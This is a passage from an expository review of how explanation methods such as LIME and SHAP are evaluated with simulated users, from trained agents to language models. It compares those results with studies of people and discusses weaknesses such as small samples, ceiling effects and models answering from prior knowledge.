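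An agent that learns its own way of using explanations can also score well with unfaithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary program, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, would get a near-perfect score from SimEvals, because an agent would quickly learn to spot wrong predictions by the highlighted punctuation. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to check faithfulness and stability separately. They also mention earlier work in which the agent had explanations during training but not in the test. This prevents the agent from copying the answer, and it is closer to what Hase and Bansal's students did in the forward test.

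### Information that people do not use

On all three tasks, the agent with the best explainer scored at least 94%, while people scored between 67% and 82%. The explanations contained nearly everything needed for the furniture question, but people using LIME still got three in ten wrong. Their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Chen and colleagues think many of these workers learned to use LIME's weights and others never did.

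Small changes to a study can affect people without affecting an agent. In pilot studies for the furniture task, people struggled when an item had three or more measurements, so the final version had two. An early version of the instructions described a positive score as meaning that a measurement contributed to a high price. That is a fair description of an importance score, but several participants concluded that increasing the measurement would raise the price further. Chen and colleagues shortened the description so that people would learn from the feedback. The agent receives no instructions, so it would have scored the same under both versions.

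The number of examples an agent needs also does not measure how hard people will find a task. With LIME's explanations, Chen and colleagues' neural network reached 92.9% accuracy on the furniture question after four examples. A model built from decision trees, given equally informative explanations, was still at 48% after 16 examples and reached 99.6% after 64.

### Fraud analysts and their agents

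The furniture task was artificial, and the workers had no special knowledge of it. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues studied a setting where explanations might be useful in practice. Three professional analysts reviewed real online purchases for fraud. They saw up to 112 details about each purchase and, in some conditions, a fraud score from the merchant's model and the six features that contributed most to that score. The features came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, which follows a prediction through the tree and credits each feature with the changes at its splits.

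Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the merchant, so a mistake on an expensive purchase counted for more. The loss was 8.9% with the score alone, 9.7% with TreeSHAP explanations, 10.0% with TreeInterpreter, 11.6% with LIME and 9.0% with six features picked at random. These differences could have been due to chance, and the researchers found no evidence that any of the explanations improved decisions. The analysts took 51 seconds per purchase with the score alone and between 58 and 67 seconds with real explanations.

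An earlier study with the same three analysts found that explanations improved their accuracy. In that study, every mistake counted equally and half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one. Amarasinghe and colleagues blame these simplifications for the difference in results. Tests with simulated users depend on the same kinds of choices, because the researcher also builds the questions and scores the answers.

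Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, repeated the later study with agents. Each agent trained on 1,000 purchases, and its test used the same 500 purchases that the analysts had judged in the corresponding condition. The table gives the revenue lost, with the fraud model's own decisions on the same purchases for comparison. (The analysts' figure for the score alone differs slightly from the original study's, perhaps because of how each team prepared the data.)

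| Shown with the purchase | Fraud model alone | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explainer gave the agents a statistically clear advantage over the score alone, which matches the result for the analysts. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence in favour of running agents before a user study. The evidence is rather weak, because a test too small to detect a difference would also match a study that found none. The 90% interval for the agent with the score alone ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, so wide that the test could have missed a substantial benefit from explanations.

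Martin and colleagues also note that both agents and analysts lost more with LIME than with the other two explainers, though not significantly more. The second column of the table suggests that this was because the purchases differed between conditions, rather than because of the quality of the explanations. The fraud model did worst on the purchases in the LIME condition. Compared with the fraud model on the same purchases, the agent cut losses by 37% with LIME, 30% with TreeInterpreter, 27% with the score alone and 26% with TreeSHAP.

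An agent in this task could ignore the explanation and repeat the fraud model's classification. Martin and colleagues rule this out because all the agents did better than the fraud model. But the agent without explanations also did better, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents used the explanations. It may have come from the purchase details or from a better cut-off for the score.

They then tested whether the agents could predict the analysts' decisions on individual purchases. They measured the chance that a purchase the analysts called fraudulent got a higher score than one they did not, so guessing would give 0.5. The agents, which were trained on everything the analysts saw, scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The fraud model's own score, which was just one of the things the analysts saw, did about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73.

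Agents are more useful for trying out untested designs. When Martin and colleagues removed the purchase details and left only the score and the explanation, the agent's losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 9.7% with TreeSHAP and 15.2% with LIME. Only the rise for LIME was statistically significant. Perhaps analysts could work faster from six well-chosen features than from 112. A study with analysts would be needed to find out whether they would accept such a screen and make good decisions with it.

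### Good averages and poor individual predictions

Automatic scores for text explanations also work better on average than in individual cases. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) scored explanations by deleting the listed words and recording the average drop in the model's probability. She then showed crowdworkers the same texts with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess the model's output. On film reviews, the two evaluations ranked the explainers in largely the same way.

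| Explainer | Average drop in probability | Correct guesses by people |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.008 | 52.2% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.213 | 79.8% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.243 | 85.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.244 | 86.8% |

For individual explanations, the link was much weaker. Nguyen correlated each explanation's deletion score with the share of workers who guessed correctly. The correlation never exceeded 0.37, and for one group of newsgroup messages it was −0.16, so workers tended to guess slightly worse when explanations had better deletion scores.

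One message from the atheism newsgroup shows how this can happen. The classifier confidently labelled it "Christianity", and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". These words were more common in the Christianity group, so the explanation was accurate, and deleting a few of them changed the label. The workers read the message, saw that it came from an atheist forum, and guessed "atheism". An agent trained on enough examples would learn that "thank" and "mail" count towards "Christianity" in this model, but people who see only a handful of messages have no reason to suspect it.

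### Agents with limited memory

One way to narrow the gap is to make the agent less capable. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used a decision tree limited to two checks per answer. They trained it on ten examples, about as many as a person would study in one sitting, and rounded every number it received to one significant figure. For predicting outputs, they also built a version that could use only the two largest weights in an explanation, to imitate someone in a hurry.

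They didn't compare LIME with SHAP. They constructed lists of weights with chosen properties, so that a result would show why an explanation helped. Some lists had the highest possible local fidelity. Sparse lists used few features, and robust lists stayed the same for neighbouring inputs. The agents' results led to different recommendations for different tasks:

| Task | Best explanations for the agent |
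|---|---|
| Say whether the model used a forbidden feature | highest local fidelity |
| Say whether a change to one feature raises or lowers the output | robust |
| Predict the output | highest local fidelity or sparse |
| Predict the output using only two weights | sparse |

In the task about changes to a feature, the model's output followed a steady trend with ripples on top, much like x − 0.001·sin(5000x). The weights with the highest fidelity agreed most closely with the model near the input because they followed the ripples. The robust weights followed the trend, so they gave better answers about larger changes.

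Nofshin and colleagues tested these predictions by recruiting people online to diagnose imaginary aliens, a subject nobody knows anything about beforehand. Of 287 participants, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten for each combination of task and explanation. The agents had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven of these held for all participants, 13 held for the better-scoring half of each group, and none was significant in the opposite direction.

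The absence of reversals is encouraging, but with ten people per group, the study could have detected only large differences in either direction. The figure of 13 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if one explanation produces more varied scores than another, its better-scoring half can come out ahead even when the two are equally good on average. Nofshin and colleagues also favoured test questions that the agent had answered correctly only with the best explanation. On ordinary questions, the differences between explanations would probably be smaller for people too.

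In the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the agent. Both learned from the ten examples that a large weight on the forbidden feature meant the model had used it. The agent's decision tree set its cut-off as high as the examples allowed, so it missed cases where the weight was small. Most people set the cut-off at zero. The instructions had told them what the weights meant, whereas the tree had only the numbers to learn from.

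## Language models as simulated users

Unlike the decision tree in the alien experiment, a language model can read instructions and needs no training for the task. A researcher can therefore give it nearly the same text that a human participant would receive and collect thousands of answers within days. Researchers disagree about how much those answers reveal about people.

### What the prompt contains

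Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran adapted versions of five studies with human participants on 14 language models. In one study, participants judge from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The prompt tells the language model to pretend to be a participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning. It lists the features and the two possible answers, shows five people with their correct labels, and describes a new person. In the LIME condition, the prompt also gives a classifier's prediction and the LIME weight of each feature, written out as text. The language model has to reason step by step and put its final answer between markers so that a program can extract it.

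A second condition replaces the LIME weights with the two most similar people from the training data, along with their labels and the classifier's predictions for them. A control condition gives no prediction and no explanation. Each language model answered 416 questions per condition.

Kenny and colleagues then ranked the conditions by the language model's average accuracy and compared this ranking with the one from the original study. They don't expect the averages to match, because in earlier replications language models reproduced the direction of an effect better than its size. A stricter test would check whether the language model's answers match people's answers to the same questions.

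### Agreement with five human studies

The table shows results averaged over the 14 language models. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Study | What it compares | Average rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule from examples | counterfactual examples, causal explanations, examples only | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
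| Judging income | similar people, LIME, no advice | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Choosing a film | six explanations of a recommendation, counting "none" | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | three sets of information about the data and the model | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| Accepting a plan to get a loan | cost of the plan against willingness to follow it | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |
| All five | | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.67) |

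Three of the studies have only three conditions, which makes a positive correlation easy to get. With three conditions, the rank correlation is 1 − S/4, where S is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks of each condition. If people rank the conditions A, B, C, the six possible rankings score as follows:

| Language model's ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 |
| B, A, C or A, C, B | 0.5 |
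| B, C, A or C, A, B | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | −1 |

Half of all random rankings therefore give a positive correlation, so a single positive result is weak evidence. The results as a whole are better than chance. Across the 14 language models and the three studies with three conditions, 39 of the 42 correlations are positive and 18 are exactly 1. Random rankings would give about 21 positive correlations and seven that are exactly 1. But the 42 correlations aren't independent, because the language models learned from similar text and all worked on adaptations of the same few studies.

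A language model can also score a correlation of 0.5 while making a serious mistake. In the income study, people did best when the explanation showed them similar people, next best with no advice and worst with LIME. Nine of the 14 language models scored 0.5, so each swapped two neighbouring conditions, putting either LIME ahead of no advice or no advice ahead of similar people. Either way, a researcher who relied on the model would have been wrong about whether one of the explanations was better than no advice.

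Overall, GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with the human studies, at 0.88 (0.66 to 0.90), and Gemma 3 27B agreed least, at 0.31 (−0.09 to 0.71). Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human ranking exactly in two studies but scored −0.50 on the diabetes task, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.51.

The intervals cover only the variation in the language models' answers, because Kenny and colleagues treat the human rankings as fixed. In the study on learning a rule, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual examples, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with examples only, so a new group of people might well produce a different order. The loan study's figure is the correlation between a plan's low cost and the language model's willingness to follow it, not a direct comparison of language models with people. A positive value counts as agreement because an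 earlier study found the same tendency in people. Without the loan study, the average is about 0.68.

### When a ranking survives biased answers

A language model can give the wrong averages and still get the ranking right. Write h₁ and h₂ for people's average scores with two explanations, and e₁ and e₂ for the language model's errors, meaning the amounts by which its averages exceed theirs. Kenny and colleagues show that the order is sure to survive if

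|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

Suppose a language model scores 20 points higher than people both with counterfactual examples and with causal explanations. Its averages are then 83.6% and 81.4%, in the right order. If it scores 20 points too high with the first and 23 too high with the second, its averages are 83.6% and 84.4%, and the order is wrong. (A large difference in errors does no harm when it widens the gap in the right direction.)

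Nobody can check this condition without knowing how people would score, which the language model was supposed to estimate. The best available guide is how far apart people's average scores are in the two conditions being compared. Over 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, more language models tended to get the order right when this difference was larger (correlation 0.54). Many of the pairs share a condition, so this is only a rough pattern, but it fits the formula. It also means that language models are most dependable for large differences, which a small study with people would detect too. Kenny and colleagues limit their argument to explanations of clearly different kinds, and none of their five studies compares LIME with SHAP.

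The errors also have to be similar across conditions, and in at least one other field they aren't. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated with real customers of an AI shopping assistant. With people in the United States, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers was 60%. The two groups of tasks were still in the right order, but the gap between them shrank from 60 points to about eight. Some shrinkage was expected, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their results with simulated customers, and luck will have put some tasks in the extreme groups. Still, a test comparing two explanations could easily go wrong if one of them made the task harder.

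The income study's ranking is hard to interpret. Participants in the control condition see no prediction from the classifier, so a difference between LIME and the control combines the effects of the explanation and the prediction. The classifier was right in only 62.5% of the chosen cases, so following it would lower the accuracy of anyone who could do better alone. Only the comparison between LIME and the similar-people condition isolates the effect of the explanation.

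The original study also had a text version, in which participants inferred someone's profession from a short biography. Kenny and colleagues left it out of the main average because the language models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. That decision is reasonable, but it excludes the study closest to LIME's original use on text, and this lack of room for improvement seems to be common in text tasks.

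### Answering without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem by replicating and extending ConSim, a method that Poché and others introduced in 2025. ConSim tests simulatability with a language model instead of a person. The prompt describes a classification task, shows 20 texts with the black-box model's predictions, and may add explanations of those predictions. The language model then predicts the black-box model's output for 20 new texts. These texts come without explanations, so the language model can't copy the answer from an explanation as the SimEvals agents could.

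The black-box model classifies half of the 40 texts correctly, so a language model that ignored it and always gave the correct label would score about 0.5. Yet language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when the prompt contained only the task and the class names, with no examples of the black-box model's behaviour.

Take 100 new texts, of which the black-box model classifies 50 correctly and 50 wrongly. A score of 0.7 means 70 matches. At most 50 of these can come from the texts that the black-box model got right, so at least 20 come from its errors, which is 40% of them. In general, if *a* is the share of matches on correct outputs and *b* the share on errors, the score is (a + b)/2, so

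b ≥ 2 × score − 1

and *b* has to be larger still if the language model misses some of the correct outputs. A language model can match errors it knows nothing about if it makes the same ones. This probably happens with ambiguous texts, and with texts that the dataset labels wrongly, where both models give the more sensible answer and the test counts it as an error.

Explanations added little to these scores. The researchers tested three kinds: word weights, with LIME representing ten methods; short rationales written by another language model; and concepts, which are groups of related words that stand for patterns inside the black-box model. The table shows the effect of adding LIME's weights to the 20 examples.

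| Language model | Effect of LIME's weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | small but statistically significant gain |
| Gemma-4-12B | no significant change |
| Phi-4 | no significant change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | significant loss |

LIME was chosen because it ranked first among the methods that assign weights to words. But its average lead over each of the others, including KernelSHAP, was 0.001 to 0.004, and none of the differences was significant, so a researcher could not have used this test to choose among these methods. The best concept explanations usually raised the score by one to three points, except with Llama, where they did not help.

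These results may mean that the explanations contain little useful information. That would agree with Hase and Bansal's study of people, in which LIME barely helped with film reviews. A small gain may therefore be the correct result rather than a fault of the simulated user.

Poché and colleagues favour a different reading, which they call the shortcut hypothesis: the language model mostly solves the classification task itself, and the explanations change its answers only slightly. The clearest evidence comes from IMDB film reviews. Given only the class names, every language model labelled more than 90% of the reviews correctly. Half of the black-box model's outputs were wrong, so the language models' agreement with it stayed between 45% and 53% for all kinds of prompt. Neither the examples nor the explanations led them to predict the black-box model's mistakes.

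The other evidence is less direct. Any two kinds of prompt led to the same answer 77% to 90% of the time. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as counting against it. A person would probably learn more from the first, but the average score was 0.712 with both. Scores generally fell when the researchers told the language model to reproduce the black-box model's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". Explanations helped most for classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model's own knowledge was less useful.

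Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the language models ignored the explanations. People also rely on what they already know, as Nguyen's crowdworkers did with the message from the atheist forum. But language models are more likely to do so because they have expertise in more topics than most participants.

### Hiding the class names

ConSim replaces class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" so that the language model can't answer from the text and its general knowledge alone. The model has to learn from the examples and explanations which texts belong to which label.

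Poché and colleagues tested this defence with an explanation that contains no information about how the black-box model works. It gives the name of the predicted class as the reason for every prediction. When the class names are visible, the explanation is that the model chose "surgeon" because of "surgeon". The average score in this case was within 0.002 of the score with no explanation. When the names are hidden, the same explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon".

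When the names were hidden, this empty explanation scored 0.022 higher than the best genuine concept method and 0.138 higher than giving no explanation. Once the language model knew what the labels meant, it could go back to classifying the texts itself.

Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a reader can guess them from related words. The researchers did not test LIME with hidden names, but a reader who saw a positive weight for "teeth" could infer that Class_0 is probably "dentist". The same weight may also accurately describe what the black-box model uses. A higher score could come from the hint about the class name or from the accurate description of the model, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

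Poché and colleagues recommend five controls:

- Include more of the black-box model's errors than would occur naturally, so that the score depends on its particular behaviour.
- Include an explanation that only reveals the labels, and check that genuine explanations beat it.
- Use several language models, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of the effects as well as their significance.
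- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't solve from what it already knows.

The language models in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Kenny and colleagues included some far more capable models, which might make better use of an explanation. But the excluded biography study suggests that such models would also have more knowledge of the task, so greater ability might not reduce the problem.

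### Predicting a model from its own account

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) compares simulated users directly with people. It tests whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question. For example, after seeing how the model answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", a participant might have to predict its answer when "car" is changed to "sports car". The participant predicts first without the explanation and then with it.

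Twenty-eight volunteers made predictions about GPT-4, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Even with 700 predictions in each phase, the standard error of such a difference would be about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, did the same task with explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. The average gain was 30 to 32 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 to 16 points for GPT-4.1. A researcher who took these figures at face value would expect a large benefit for people.

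Much of the difference arises because the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 and changed questions that GPT-4 had written.

| | Questions it answered | Accuracy when it answered | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
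| With explanation | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose by 14.9 points, and about 13 of those points came from answering more often. If it had answered 91.9% of the questions at its original accuracy of 86.0%, its overall accuracy would have been 79.0%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, as an unsure person effectively had to, its accuracy would have risen by roughly seven points, from about 77.6% to 85.0%. People's accuracy on questions of this type rose from 46% to 47%.

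The models' individual predictions did not match people's well either. GPT-3.5-turbo made the same prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, and the published figures for GPT-4.1 average 57% in both phases. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

People and GPT-4.1 also differed in which questions explanations helped them with most. Of the seven types of changed question, people gained the most (six points) on those that added background facts. GPT-4.1 gained the least on that type (one or two points) because it was already right about 80% of the time without the explanation. The differences between types are too small in the human results to establish a ranking, so this is weak evidence against the claim that rankings stay the same when a language model replaces people. It does show how a ceiling effect in only the language model's results can change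 the order.

Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help both people and language models. For people, however, the evidence that self-explanations raise confidence is much stronger than the evidence that they improve predictions, and the results from language models did not indicate this difference.

A later experiment included word lists like those LIME produces. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three language models answer questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini then tried to use explanations of those answers to predict how the same models would answer other questions about the passages. The explanations either named the most important word or sentence according to a method similar to LIME, or gave the answering model's own step-by-step reasoning.

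| Explanation | Change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |

As a control, GPT-5 mini also used Llama's reasoning to help predict the other two models. The average gain was 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for predicting Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, such as the absence of an answer. The 24-point gain alone would overstate how much the reasoning revealed about Llama.

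### Whether the participant stays the same

In an experiment with people, chance decides who sees which explanation, so the groups are alike on average. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users can differ between groups even when every prompt contains the same description of the participant. A short description leaves out most details about a person, and the language model fills them in from whatever else is in the prompt. In their example, the model may portray a user as a serious athlete when the user talks to a technical fitness coach, but as someone less active when the coach is less technical.

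Explanations could also change what kind of person the language model imitates. A prompt full of decimal weights might suggest a participant who is comfortable with statistics, and a prompt describing two similar people might suggest someone who isn't. The model's answers would then differ even if the explanations were equally useful. The film study is probably more exposed to this problem than the income study, because its participants are asked how likely they are to see the film, which has no correct answer.

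Lin and colleagues propose an easy additional check, which is to ask the simulated participant about things the experiment can't change, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions, the model is imagining different participants in each condition. In their experiments on opinion surveys and on book and film recommendations, most language models failed this check to some degree. Adding general facts such as income and education to the participant's description sometimes made the difference larger, while adding facts closely related to the question usually reduced it.

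Simulated users can get the average result right but individual answers wrong. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four chatbots and had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots. But its individual judgements agreed with people's far less than people agreed with themselves, and the simulated users were much more alike than the real ones. This supports using language models to rank a few options, but is a reason not to use them to find out which users an explanation would help.

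### An experiment that could decide the matter

Kenny and colleagues consider rankings from language models a useful complement to other measures and a way to choose which explanations to test on people. They don't propose replacing human studies. But Poché and colleagues argue that such rankings can mislead because the scores depend mainly on the language model's prior knowledge or on labels that an explanation reveals.

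The two studies' results are compatible because each left out a comparison that the other made. Kenny and colleagues compared language models with people but included no empty or mismatched explanations, so some of the agreement between models and people could have come from something other than the explanations. Poché and colleagues did include an empty explanation, but they tested no people, so their study doesn't show whether people would have ranked the explanations differently.

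A decisive experiment would ask people and several language models to predict a black-box model's output for new inputs after studying explained examples. The inputs would describe something invented, like the imaginary aliens, so that neither group could rely on prior knowledge, and the black-box model would follow a known rule that common sense wouldn't suggest. Each participant would see one of five things: LIME's weights, SHAP's credits, LIME's weights for a different black-box model, an explanation that reveals only the labels, or no explanation. Both groups would have to answer every question, and the experiment would need enough people to establish with reasonable certainty how the five conditions rank for them.

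If the language models ranked the five conditions as people did, and lost their advantage when the weights came from the wrong model, the case for using them as simulated users would be much stronger. If they did as well with the wrong weights as with the right ones while people did not, the shortcut hypothesis would be correct for this purpose. Both groups might also do best with the explanation that only reveals the labels. The language models would then be good substitutes for people, but the test itself would be flawed, even in a study with people.
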